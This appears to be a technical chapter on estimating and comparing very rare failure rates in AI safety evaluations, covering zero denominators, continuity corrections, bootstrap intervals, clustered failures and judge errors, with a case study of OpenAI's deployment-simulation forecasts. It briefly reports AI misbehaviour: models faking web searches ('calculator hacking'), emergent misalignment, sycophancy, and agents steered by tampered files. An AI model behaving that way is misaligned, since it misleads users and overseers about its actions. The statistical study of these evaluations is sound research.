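A judge that misses failures makes clean results even more common. If it detects a fraction TPR of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, the number of flagged outputs is approximately Poisson with mean TPR × λ. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested language-model judges on agents that carry out customer transactions and found that they detected about 20% of defect patterns. If a judge detected 20% of individual failures, the expected number of flagged outputs would fall from 10 to 2, and the chance of a clean result would rise from 0.005% to 13.5%.

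### A ratio of two vanishing rates

Suppose two models have failure rates $p_1 = rp$ and $p_2 = p$, and each is tested on n outputs. As p tends to zero with the true ratio r fixed, the pair of estimated rates converges in probability to (0, 0) in all three regimes. The function x/y is undefined there, and no assigned value would make it continuous, because points arbitrarily close to (0, 0) can have a ratio of 2, 0.5 or anything else. The limit is therefore a discontinuity of x/y with probability one, so the continuous mapping theorem doesn't apply.

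The ratio may still converge, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example, the function equals 1 above zero and 0 elsewhere, and the theorem's conclusion fails for the sequence 1/n. The conclusion holds for −1/n, which also converges to the jump at 0, because the function equals 0 at every term and at the limit.

For the ratio of failure rates, dividing both estimates by p settles the matter when np grows:

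$$\frac{K_1/n}{K_2/n} = \frac{K_1/(np)}{K_2/(np)}.$$

The new denominator has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/(np). If np tends to infinity, this variance tends to zero, so the denominator converges to 1, and the numerator converges to r by the same argument. The rescaled pair then converges to (r, 1). Since x/y is continuous there, the theorem now shows that the estimated ratio converges to r. An evaluator doesn't need to know p to compute the ratio, because p cancels.

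The delta method also still works, with $\sqrt{np}$ in place of $\sqrt{n}$. On the log scale, the standard error for two independent samples is about $\sqrt{1/\lambda_1 + 1/\lambda_2}$. If again $p = 1/\sqrt{n}$, and $r = 2$, the standard error falls from 0.12 at 10,000 outputs per model to 0.039 at a million and 0.012 at 100 million, even though both failure rates approach zero.

If np stays near a fixed λ, the rescaling doesn't help. The denominator converges to a Poisson variable divided by λ, which equals zero with probability $e^{-\lambda}$, and a zero stays zero when rescaled. If np tends to zero, K₂/(np) converges in probability to 0 even though its mean is 1 for every n, because nearly all evaluations give 0 and a few give values large enough to keep the average at 1.

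### Counts in place of rates

An evaluator can also compute the ratio from the failure counts. With equal sample sizes the ratio is the same, but the theorem applies differently. Small counts stay distinct, whereas dividing them by a large n brings them all close to zero.

A function is continuous at a point if inputs close enough to that point give outputs close to its value there. Within a distance of one half of a pair of whole numbers such as (4, 2), the only pair of whole numbers is (4, 2) itself, so the requirement holds automatically. Every function on pairs of integers is continuous, including k₁/k₂, once the evaluator has decided what value to give k/0. It could be 999, or a zero-count correction could supply it. There are then no discontinuities left, and in the rare-failure regime the continuous mapping theorem applies:

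$$g(K_1, K_2) \xrightarrow{d} g(N_1, N_2),$$

where N₁ and N₂ are Poisson variables with means λ₁ and λ₂.

The estimated ratio converges in distribution to a ratio of two random counts, not to the true ratio λ₁/λ₂. Suppose the expected failure counts are λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 2, from separate samples of equal size, so that the true ratio is 2. The estimate is exactly 2 in about 11% of evaluations. In 15% it is below 1, which makes the more harmful model look safer, and in 17% it is a finite value of 4 or more. In another 13.5% the denominator is zero, so the reported value depends on the evaluator's convention for k/0. These percentages are the same at a million outputs per model as at ten million, if the expected counts stay at 4 and 2.

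*Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) also distinguishes the ratio of observed counts from the ratio of the underlying rates. In its simulations, the ratio of counts has an irregular distribution with infinite and undefined values, and some fine-scale irregularity remains even when the counts are not especially small. The ratio of rates avoids these problems because a Poisson rate is positive by definition. The paper recommends using the difference between two counts to assess how far they might diverge, since a difference requires no division.

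So the theorem's condition can hold when the estimate is still useless. The estimate is consistent only if np grows.

### Counts that are no longer whole numbers

The argument for counts relies on the gaps between whole numbers. Many evaluations adjust their counts, and some adjustments close the gaps.

Fixed weights keep the total discrete. If an evaluator counts a mild failure as 1 and a severe one as 10, every possible total is still a whole number. With any finite set of fixed positive weights, only finitely many totals fall below any given value, so there are gaps between the possible totals. Weights do change the distribution, however. *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications* (2013) describes the resulting compound Poisson distribution. Its mean is the sum of each weight times its expected count, and its variance is the same sum with the weights squared. With 2 expected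 mild failures and 0.2 expected severe ones, the weighted total has mean 4 and variance 22. Relative to its mean, it varies as much as an unweighted Poisson count with an expected value of 0.73.

Other weights change from one evaluation to the next. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate very low error rates by sampling more often from inputs on which a model tends to fail. To correct the resulting bias, they weight each failure by the input's original sampling probability divided by its new one. The new probabilities are learned from the model's failures, so the possible totals don't lie on a fixed grid across evaluations. If weights can be arbitrarily small, a total can also be arbitrarily close to zero without being zero. A ratio with that total in its denominator is then very large, whatever value the evaluator assigned to k/0. The function is therefore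 discontinuous at a denominator of zero, and the limit puts positive probability there, so the theorem again does not apply.

Correcting for judge errors creates the same problem and can also make a count negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction, which dates from 1978. For a failure rate it is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{K/n - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

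where K is the number of outputs that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake. Evaluators estimate TPR and FPR from a set of outputs with human labels, so the corrected value can fall anywhere on a continuous scale.

Suppose a judge flags 14 of 1,000 outputs from one model and 10 of 1,000 from another. The factor TPR − FPR cancels in the ratio of corrected rates. If the estimated FPR is 0.98%, the ratio is (14 − 9.8)/(10 − 9.8) = 21. If it is 1.02%, the ratio is (14 − 10.2)/(10 − 10.2) = −19. At exactly 1%, the denominator is zero, and no value assigned to the ratio there can make it continuous.

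The theorem's conclusion can fail here, as well as its condition. Suppose the corrected denominator is K₂ + 1/n. The added 1/n vanishes as n grows, so the denominator has the same Poisson limit as K₂. But whenever K₂ is zero and K₁ isn't, the ratio equals nK₁, which grows without limit instead of converging to the value assigned to k/0.

The correction is itself a ratio, and its denominator, TPR − FPR, is close to zero when the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at similar rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals much wider. A different problem arises when the judge flags nothing, as happened in one of the tests in *Catching One in Five*. If FPR is zero, the corrected rate is then zero divided by TPR, which is zero however many failures the judge misses.

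### A limit theorem for small denominators

Derumigny and colleagues extend the delta method to ratios of averages, $\bar{X}/\bar{Y}$, whose distributions change with n. Their theorem sorts sequences by the signal-to-noise ratio of the denominator, which is its true mean divided by the standard error of its estimate:

$$\text{SNR}_n = \frac{E[Y]}{\text{sd}(Y)/\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the signal-to-noise ratio tends to infinity, the usual linear approximation holds for the estimated ratio's error, which is approximately normal after rescaling. Delta-method intervals are then valid, although they may not get narrower as n grows. If the signal-to-noise ratio tends to a constant C, the limit is not normal and contains a term of the form 1/(C + W), where W is normal. If it tends to zero, noise in the numerator is divided by noise in the denominator, and in some cases the limit is of the Cauchy type. In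 all three cases, the theorem also requires the probability of a zero denominator to tend to zero.

The paper's Bernoulli example, in which Y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, applies to a failure rate. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{np/(1-p)}$, or about $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for small p, where $\lambda = np$. According to the paper, this example always falls in the first case, but that is true only if np tends to infinity, which the requirement about zero denominators forces. With $p = n^{-b}$, delta-method intervals are valid when b is below 1. With λ fixed at 2, the signal-to-noise ratio stays near 1.4, but the probability of a zero denominator tends to 13.5%, so none of the three cases applies.

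In the first case, the theorem's conclusion holds even though one of its assumptions fails. The theorem assumes that third moments stay bounded after the variables are rescaled to a stable variance. A Bernoulli variable with p tending to zero violates this, because rescaling turns a single failure into a value of about $1/\sqrt{p}$. But the central limit theorem for such sequences only needs these moments to be small compared with a power of n, which for Bernoulli variables means that np tends to infinity.

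The paper's simulations show how slowly the approximation can improve as the sample grows. X and Y were both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. X had a mean of 1, and Y had a mean between 0.01 and 0.75. The coverage of delta-method intervals was computed over 5,000 samples for each setting. With a denominator mean of 0.01, coverage came close to 95% only above 300,000 observations.

That figure doesn't apply to a failure rate of 0.01. A normal variable with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 1 is almost pure noise, whereas a yes/no variable with the same mean has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The normal denominator therefore needs 300,000 observations to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.5, while the yes/no denominator needs about 3,000, with 30 expected failures. The paper's rule of thumb, based on its finite-sample bounds, similarly requires 400,000 observations for a 95%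 interval in the normal case and 3,960 in the yes/no case, or about 40 expected failures.

In a second set of simulations, the denominator's mean shrank like $n^{-b}$ while its standard deviation stayed at 1. Coverage seemed to approach 95% for b below 1/2 and to fall towards zero for b above 1/2. A failure rate can shrink faster, up to b = 1, and still give valid intervals, because its standard deviation shrinks too.

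The coverage comparison across yes/no denominators averaged only over samples in which the denominator wasn't zero. At λ = 1 this would leave out 37% of evaluations, so a coverage figure computed this way overstates how often an evaluator gets a correct interval.

The application to French wage data has the same structure as a safety evaluation with a large sample and few failures. The survey has 204,246 observations, but only 44 with monthly wages above 20,000 euros and 17 above 30,000. For the share of women among the very highest earners, the lower end of the delta-method interval is below zero, which is impossible for a share. By the rule of thumb, the interval becomes unreliable once the wage threshold is a little above 20,000 euros, where about 40 people remain in the denominator.

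### Clustered failures

The Poisson limit assumes independent outputs, and sampling repeatedly from the same prompts can make observing no failures far more likely than $e^{-\lambda}$. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce a harmful output and the others never do. An evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and samples ten outputs from each, so the expected number of failures is $\lambda = 10$. If all 1,000 outputs were independent, the chance of no failures would be about 1 in 23,000. But the evaluator will see no failures if none of the 100 prompts is a harmful one, and the chance of that is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

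The failure count in this example is ten times the number of failing prompts, which is approximately Poisson with mean 1. Sampling 100 outputs from each prompt would raise the expected failure count to 100, but the chance of seeing no failures would stay at 37%. The normal approximation would be badly wrong even at λ = 100, because the relevant count is the expected number of failing prompts, which is still 1.

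Real failures can be this concentrated. Kim and colleagues studied arithmetic word problems generated from templates, and found that 82% of one model's errors on one template occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. For two other models, on other templates, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the errors. These were arithmetic mistakes rather than harmful outputs, but the mechanism would be the same. Even when failures are concentrated, the binomial model holds if every output comes from a freshly drawn prompt, because each output then fails with probability p independently of the rest. The model breaks down when prompts are reused or when many of them are built from a few templates.

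The usual adjustment is the **design effect**,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Dividing n by the design effect gives an effective sample size. In the example above ρ is 1, the design effect is 10 and the effective sample size is 100, which gives the right answer of 37%. Kaur warns that the formula is an approximation for variances and gives only a rough guide to the chance of a zero count. A small change to the example bears this out. If 2% of prompts fail, each on half of its outputs, the overall rate is still 1%. The correlation is about 0.49, the effective sample size about 183, and the binomial formula with that sample size gives a 16% chance of no failures. The true chance is 13%.

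*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. Its 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts, repeated across eight model variants and three sets of guardrails. The design effect was 5.15, so the effective sample size was about 1,716 and the published intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. If failures with p = 0.001 clustered as strongly, the same rough formula would give about an 18% chance of observing no failures, compared with 0.015% for 8,830 independent responses.

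Evaluators often don't publish enough detail to make this adjustment. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts about half of the responses were judged more harmful. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so a reader can compute an interval for the share of prompts that produce them (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

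## Ratios of failure rates when the denominator count can be zero

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on separate samples, and failures are rare enough that the failure counts K₁ and K₂ are approximately independent Poisson variables with means λ₁ and λ₂. Each count Kᵢ is zero with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$ and nonzero with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda_i}$, so multiplying these probabilities across the two models gives the chance of each combination of zero and nonzero counts.

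| Estimated ratio | Probability | λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 | λ₁ = λ₂ = 5 | λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/0 | $e^{-\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$ | 1.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Infinite (only K₂ is zero) | $(1-e^{-\lambda_1})\,e^{-\lambda_2}$ | 11.7% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Zero (only K₁ is zero) | $e^{-\lambda_1}(1-e^{-\lambda_2})$ | 11.7% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| Ordinary (both positive) | $(1-e^{-\lambda_1})(1-e^{-\lambda_2})$ | 74.8% | 98.7% | 39.3% |

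The last column is typical of a comparison between a weak model and a strong one. As the difference between the two models grows, an evaluator is more likely to want to quote a ratio, and the safer model is more likely to have no failures.

Counts this small occur in published benchmarks. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tampered files in an agent's working environment can steer it into unsafe actions. In one risk domain, attacks succeeded in 30.8% of cases against OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4 and in 7.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The domain has only 26 cases, so the counts are 8 and 2, and their ratio is 4. One fewer success against Claude Code would have doubled the ratio to 8, and two fewer would have made it infinite. If the two sets of runs were independent, the log-scale interval would be 0.94 to 17, which includes 1.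 Over all 155 cases, the counts are 69 and 24, and the ratio is 2.9 with an interval of 1.9 to 4.3.

### Drop it, call it infinite, or add one half

When the denominator count is zero, evaluators commonly drop the comparison, report the ratio as infinite, or apply a zero-count correction, usually by adding one half to both counts.

The table below compares the three when both expected counts are 2 (a true ratio of 1) and when they are 10 and 0.5 (a true ratio of 20). The samples are equal in size and large enough that the 1/n terms in the standard error are negligible. All intervals are the log-scale intervals described earlier, except that in the infinity row the interval is all positive numbers whenever either count is zero.

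| Convention | Average ratio (true 1) | Coverage (true 1) | Average ratio (true 20) | Coverage (true 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the comparison if either count is zero | 1.33 | 99.9% of those kept | 8.8 | 89.9% of those kept |
| Report infinity | Infinite | 99.9% | Infinite | 96.0% |
| Add one half to both counts | 1.60 | Over 99.9% | 15.2 | 91.7% |

Dropping comparisons whose denominator count is zero distorts the reported ratio most when the true ratio is large. If the expected denominator count is 0.5, the count averages 1.27 in the comparisons that remain, because each remaining count is at least 1. The reported ratio therefore cannot exceed the numerator's count, and it averages 8.8 when the true ratio is 20.

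Coverage figures depend just as much on the convention. When both expected counts are 2, 99.9% of the intervals that an evaluator can compute contain the true ratio. The figure falls to 74.7% if an evaluation with no interval counts as a miss. The same method can therefore look too cautious or badly broken, and a published coverage figure means little unless the reader knows how zeros were handled. For example, Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021), in *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression*, computed nearly exact coverage for nine kinds of interval for a ratio of two Poisson rates, but only over pairs in which both counts were positive. They also recommend counting misses above and below the true value separately. When the true ratio is 20, every miss in the table is an interval wholly below 20, so all the errors make the riskier model look closer to the safer one than it is.

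The 96.0% coverage in the infinity row is weak evidence that the method works, because in 61% of those evaluations the interval runs from zero to infinity, which contains any ratio. A lower limit above zero would have been informative, because ten failures against none is good evidence that the first model fails more often.

Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, say that when both counts are zero, the only sensible interval for the ratio is zero to infinity, because the data contain no information about it. They would exclude these cases from coverage calculations, because in practice nobody reports a ratio after seeing no events of either kind. If both expected counts are 0.5, 37% of evaluations give 0/0. Counting the interval as correct in those evaluations would make it appear to have 95% coverage even if it contained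 the true ratio in only 92% of the rest.

Cousins and colleagues note that several earlier studies did include the 0/0 cases. One was *Estimating the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Price and Bonett, 2000), the study usually cited in favour of adding one half on the log scale. Later work has mostly found the correction conservative. In the simulations in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the half-corrected interval was the most conservative of four when the control group's event rate was 5% or 15%. But the true ratios in those simulations ranged only from 0.2 to 5, which excludes the ratio of 20 in the table and most of the widely publicised ratios in AI safety.

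Software defaults can determine how zero denominators are handled before the evaluator has considered the problem. The survey procedure in the statistics package SAS, for example, displays a ratio as infinity when the numerator is positive and the denominator is zero, and as a missing value when both are zero. An average that skips missing values then automatically drops the 0/0 comparisons.

This matters when an evaluator pools ratios over many harm categories. Medicine has long had the same problem when combining trials of rare side effects. Wei and colleagues discuss a review of physical distancing that left out 7 of its 32 studies, which recorded no infections in either group. Leaving them out may have biased the combined estimate. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* reports that the combined treatment effect of the blood thinner heparin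 was statistically significant when trials with no events were excluded, but not when they were included with a correction based on group size. An AI evaluator who averages ratios over twenty categories and skips those in which neither model failed likewise leaves out the categories where the two models performed alike.

### Thirteen failures against none

Suppose one model fails 13 times in 1,000 outputs and another never fails in 1,000. Adding one half to each count, and one to each sample size, gives

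$$\frac{13.5/1001}{0.5/1001} = 27.$$

The standard error of the logarithm is $\sqrt{1/13.5 + 1/0.5 - 2/1001} \approx 1.44$, and the interval runs from about 1.6 to 454.

Now suppose both samples are ten times as large, with 130 failures in 10,000 against none in 10,000. The observed failure rates are still 1.3% and zero, but the corrected ratio is 130.5/0.5 = 261, with an interval of about 16 to 4,200. The larger failure-free sample does support a higher lower limit. But the corrected ratio rose from 27 to 261 only because the numerator grew with the sample while the denominator stayed at the 0.5 that the evaluator had added. With equal samples and a zero count in the denominator, the corrected ratio is always 2K₁ + 1.

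The ratio depends on the constant added to both counts. For counts of 13 and 0, adding 1 instead of one half gives a ratio of 14, and adding 0.1 gives 131. *Comparative safety profiles of dupilumab and nemolizumab in prurigo nodularis*, a comparison of two drugs for a skin disease, warns of this sensitivity and gives the smallest example, in which one event against none becomes a ratio of 3.0. The paper describes this as a reduction from infinity that could hide a real risk, but 3.0 could just as easily exaggerate one.

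The constant also determines most of the interval's width. The zero count contributes 1/0.5 = 2 to the squared standard error, and the 13 failures contribute only 0.07. Any corrected interval with a zero denominator count and a reasonably large numerator therefore runs from about one sixteenth of the estimate to sixteen times it. An exact interval for 13 against 0 starts at about 3 and has no upper limit, so the corrected interval starts too low and has an upper limit that the data don't support.

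The invented bound can reduce the interval's coverage to almost zero. Suppose the true failure rates are 1.3% and 0.001%, a ratio of 1,300. With 1,000 outputs per model, the second model records no failures in 99% of evaluations. In those evaluations, the interval's upper limit reaches 1,300 only if the first model fails at least 40 times. The expected number is about 13, so the interval almost never contains the true ratio.

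Some evaluators add one half only when a count is zero, so 13 failures against 1 gives a ratio of 13, and 13 against 0 gives 27. Always adding it changes the first ratio to 9 and leaves the second at 27. When sample sizes differ, the correction can also produce a difference between two models that had no failures. If one model had none in 1,000 outputs and the other had none in 100, the corrected ratio is 101/1001, or about 0.1. The first model then appears about ten times safer only because the evaluator tested it more.

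*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, recommends reporting the counts and an interval for the absolute difference, rather than a ratio, when the reference count is zero. The difference is 1.3 percentage points both for 13 failures against 0 in 1,000 and for 130 against 0 in 10,000. It doesn't show how many times safer the model with no failures is, but the data put no upper limit on that ratio.

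### What the bootstrap does with a small denominator

Evaluators often turn to the bootstrap when they distrust a formula. Its percentile version redraws each model's n outputs with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed ratios as the interval. If the denominator has K failures in n outputs, each redrawn output is a failure with probability K/n, and a whole resample contains none with probability

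$$\left(1-\frac{K}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-K}.$$

For K = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the share of resamples with a zero denominator is 37%, 13.5%, 5.0% and 1.8%. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of resamples exceed, so with a reasonably large numerator it is infinite whenever K is 3 or less. For a 99% interval, it is infinite whenever K is 5 or less. With K = 0, every resample has a zero denominator, so even thousands of repetitions produce no usable ratio.

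The upper limit changes abruptly at the threshold. With 13 failures in the numerator and samples of 1,000, it is infinite for K = 3 and about 18 for K = 4. Code that silently discards infinite values would report an upper limit of about 17 at K = 3, because it drops the resamples that made the limit infinite.

A zero in the numerator causes the opposite failure. Every resample then has a ratio of zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point [0, 0], as the naive interval for a single rate does when there are no failures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare language models, notes this collapse for all-zero samples. It is harder to notice than an infinite upper limit because [0, 0] looks like a perfectly precise estimate.

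If outputs come in groups, the evaluator should resample whole prompts, and the relevant count is the number of failing prompts. If 20 failures all come from 2 of 100 prompts, about 13% of resamples contain no failures, so the upper limit is infinite.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) guards against this with a "ratio gate", reporting a ratio only if the bootstrap interval for the denominator excludes zero. With independent outputs, this requires at least 4 failures in the denominator, by the same calculation as above. The gate prevents absurd ratios, but it is also a strict form of dropping the comparison. If both models have an expected failure count of 2, only 14% of evaluations pass. These have unusually high denominators, so their average ratio is 0.45 when the true ratio is 1. At an expected count of 10, 99% pass and the gate does little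 harm. It therefore works well as a check on evaluations that are already large enough, but badly as a way to pick reportable results from many small ones.

### Relative risk reduction

Developers often describe a safety measure by the share of failures that it removes. This **relative risk reduction** is one minus a ratio:

$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}.$$

The baseline failure rate is the denominator, so all the problems above apply here too. Suppose a safety measure has no effect, and the expected failure count is 2 both with and without it. In 11.7% of evaluations, the measure will seem to remove every failure. In another 11.7%, the baseline will have no failures, and the formula will give minus infinity.

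Nadaf's main result has a zero in the numerator. Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed a particular set of directions from the model's internal activations throughout training, judges found no misaligned answers among 2,100. The relative reduction is 100%, with a bootstrap interval of [1.0, 1.0]. Nadaf flags this interval as degenerate and attributes it to a rate that is "exactly zero rather than merely small", but only the observed rate is known to be zero. The 2,100 answers came from 83 groups of prompts. If these are a random sample of possible prompts, a true misalignment rate as high as 3.5% would leave all 83 groups clean 5% of the time. Taking the baseline as exactly 27.7%, the data are therefore compatible with a reduction as low as about 87%. This is still a large effect, which the counts alone would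 have shown.

A zero numerator still allows useful inference when the denominator count is well above zero, as *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* argues in a medical setting. For no events in 100 patients against 10 in 100, an observed reduction of 100%, one of its methods gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.69 for the relative risk, or a reduction of 31% to 99%. For none in 20 against 2 in 20, the observed reduction is also 100%, but the same method gives 0.04 to 2.96, which leaves open whether the treatment helps or harms.

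### A case study: forecasting failure rates before release

In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had to compare very small failure rates on a large scale. They tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. Another language model, acting as a judge, marked each response for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, fabricated facts or lying about the use of tools. The share of responses marked for a category was the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations with the new model.

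The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Some counts were still small. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 322 per 100,000 responses for fabricated facts down to 2.2 for remarks that the model was being evaluated. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate at which a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average.

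#### A ratio that ignores direction

To describe accuracy, Williams and colleagues used the symmetric multiplicative error of a forecast rate r₁ and a realised rate r₂:

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right).$$

A forecast of twice the true rate and a forecast of half the true rate both have an error of 2. Because either rate can be the denominator, a zero on either side makes the error infinite. The researchers therefore replaced K/N by

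$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

in all rates before taking the ratio. This is the same correction as in the 13-against-0 example.

By this measure the forecasts were usually close. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The realised rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

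Small counts can't explain that error. If the forecast came from about 200,000 simulated responses, 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three observed cases, whereas a true simulation rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70. A half-corrected log interval for the 21-fold figure would run from about 7 to 60, so the error is real but its size is uncertain. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment. They could check this by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, where the users' messages match and only the environment differs. They estimate that with a perfect simulation environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

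The error measure is less reliable in the rarest categories. It can't fall below 1, so chance differences always push it up. Even if a simulation is perfect and both samples have the same size and an expected count of 2, the corrected error is at least twofold in 44% of evaluations. Smoothing can also create an error by itself. If there are no cases in 200,000 simulated responses or in 700,000 real ones, the smoothed rates are 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000, which counts as a 3.5-fold error.

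The same caution applies to changes between models. The largest change the paper lists among its disallowed content categories is a 17.9-fold rise in extremist content, from 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5 to 2.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1. A rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is less than one case in a sample of 200,000. A rise is plausible, but the 17.9 figure depends heavily on how the researchers turned almost no cases into a rate.

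#### Why the tests used likelihood

Williams and colleagues did not use this ratio for their main hypothesis tests. In an appendix they explain that multiplicative error is what they care about in practice, because a large underestimate changes how much harm to expect, but that it "does not lend itself well to statistical testing". They wanted a score that matches how the data arise, which is as a binomial count. They chose the binomial negative log-likelihood. For a forecast p and K cases in N real responses, the score per response is

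$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big].$$

A lower score means that the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. On average over new samples, the score is lowest when the forecast equals the true rate, so a forecaster can't gain by reporting a higher or lower rate. When the count is zero, the score is −log(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small, so the observed counts could be used without smoothing. The forecasts still needed smoothing, because a forecast of exactly zero would have an infinite score if even one case appeared.

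The researchers preregistered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would beat a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The second was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's existing sets of deliberately difficult prompts. It did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected two input errors after seeing the outcomes.

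The third hypothesis, which used counts directly, was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their search would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they found nothing new.

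Likelihood avoids division by zero, but it gives more weight to errors in common categories. Compared with a perfect forecast, a 2.5-fold underestimate for fabricated facts, a common failure, raises the score by about 105 per 100,000 responses, while a 21-fold underestimate for calculator hacking raises it by about 73. For extremist content, a 3.5-fold underestimate raises it by only 2.5. The average over 20 categories therefore depends mostly on a few frequent ones, and a developer who worries most about rare and severe failures would learn little about them from these tests. The multiplicative error gives rare categories equal weight, but it is noisiest there, and neither score makes up for the missing cases.

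### Rates whose numerator is part of the denominator

**Conditional rates** look like the ratios above but behave much better. In a conditional rate, every output counted in the numerator is also counted in the denominator, whereas a ratio of two models' failure rates counts different outputs in each. One example is precision, which is K/M for a detector that flags M outputs of which K are harmful. Other examples are the share of successful attacks that leaked data and the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

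If outputs are independent, a confidence interval for a conditional rate needs no approximation. Once M is known, K follows a binomial distribution with M trials and probability q, the true conditional rate, regardless of the overall sample size or the chance of being flagged. An exact binomial interval for q has at least its stated coverage for every value of M, and therefore on average over M. If a detector flags 6 of 1,000 outputs and 3 of those 6 are harmful, the exact 95% interval for its precision is 12% to 88%. If it flags nothing, its precision could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the evaluator can report that without introducing an arbitrary constant.

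Cousins and colleagues describe a connection between the two kinds of figure. If K₁ and K₂ are independent Poisson counts, then given their total, K₁ is binomial with probability

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}.$$

The first model's share of all failures, ρ, is a conditional rate. The ratio of the first model's expected failure count to the second's is ρ/(1 − ρ), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. When the second model has no failures, the observed share is 1, and no amount of such data can rule out values of ρ arbitrarily close to 1. An interval for ρ from 0.75 to 1 is ordinary, but the corresponding interval for the ratio runs from 3 to infinity.

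One problem with conditional rates is that the denominator can shrink without anyone noticing. In another of Nadaf's experiments, adding a misalignment-inducing signal to a model's activations made 45% of its answers both coherent and misaligned. At the next higher dose this fell to about 5%, because the share of coherent answers had dropped from 98.1% to 4.7%, not because the model had recovered. Of the answers that remained coherent, 87.4% were misaligned. With 700 answers at each dose, that 87.4% is based on about 33 answers, from an even smaller number of prompts.

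One safeguard is to report a ratio only when its denominator reaches a fixed minimum count. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured the average confidence of three prompt injection detectors on the attacks they missed, so the denominator is the number of misses. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads. Biswas marks the average "not estimable" when there are fewer than ten misses. A detector that misses 1% of 263 attacks has about three misses, which is too few for such an average.

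The other difficulty is that the denominator depends on which cases each system fails on. If one detector misses 100 attacks and a better one misses 12, the 12 are probably the hardest. A difference in the detectors' confidence on their misses could then come from the attacks as well as the detectors. Dividing one conditional rate by another can also put a zero in the denominator again.

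## Harmonic means and F1 scores when successes or failures are rare

The harmonic mean of two rates, 2ab/(a + b), is better behaved than a ratio of failure rates because its denominator is zero only when both rates are zero, and its numerator shrinks faster than its denominator as both rates approach zero. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but it loses much of this advantage because precision and recall are themselves ratios of counts.

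### Continuous at zero, but without a slope

Suppose a is the smaller of the two rates and b is above zero. Then

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b} = 2a \cdot \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The last factor is between 1/2 and 1, so the harmonic mean is between a and 2a. It therefore approaches zero as both rates approach zero along any path. Defining it as zero at (0, 0) makes it continuous for all non-negative rates, so by the continuous mapping theorem the estimated harmonic mean is consistent for every pair of true rates.

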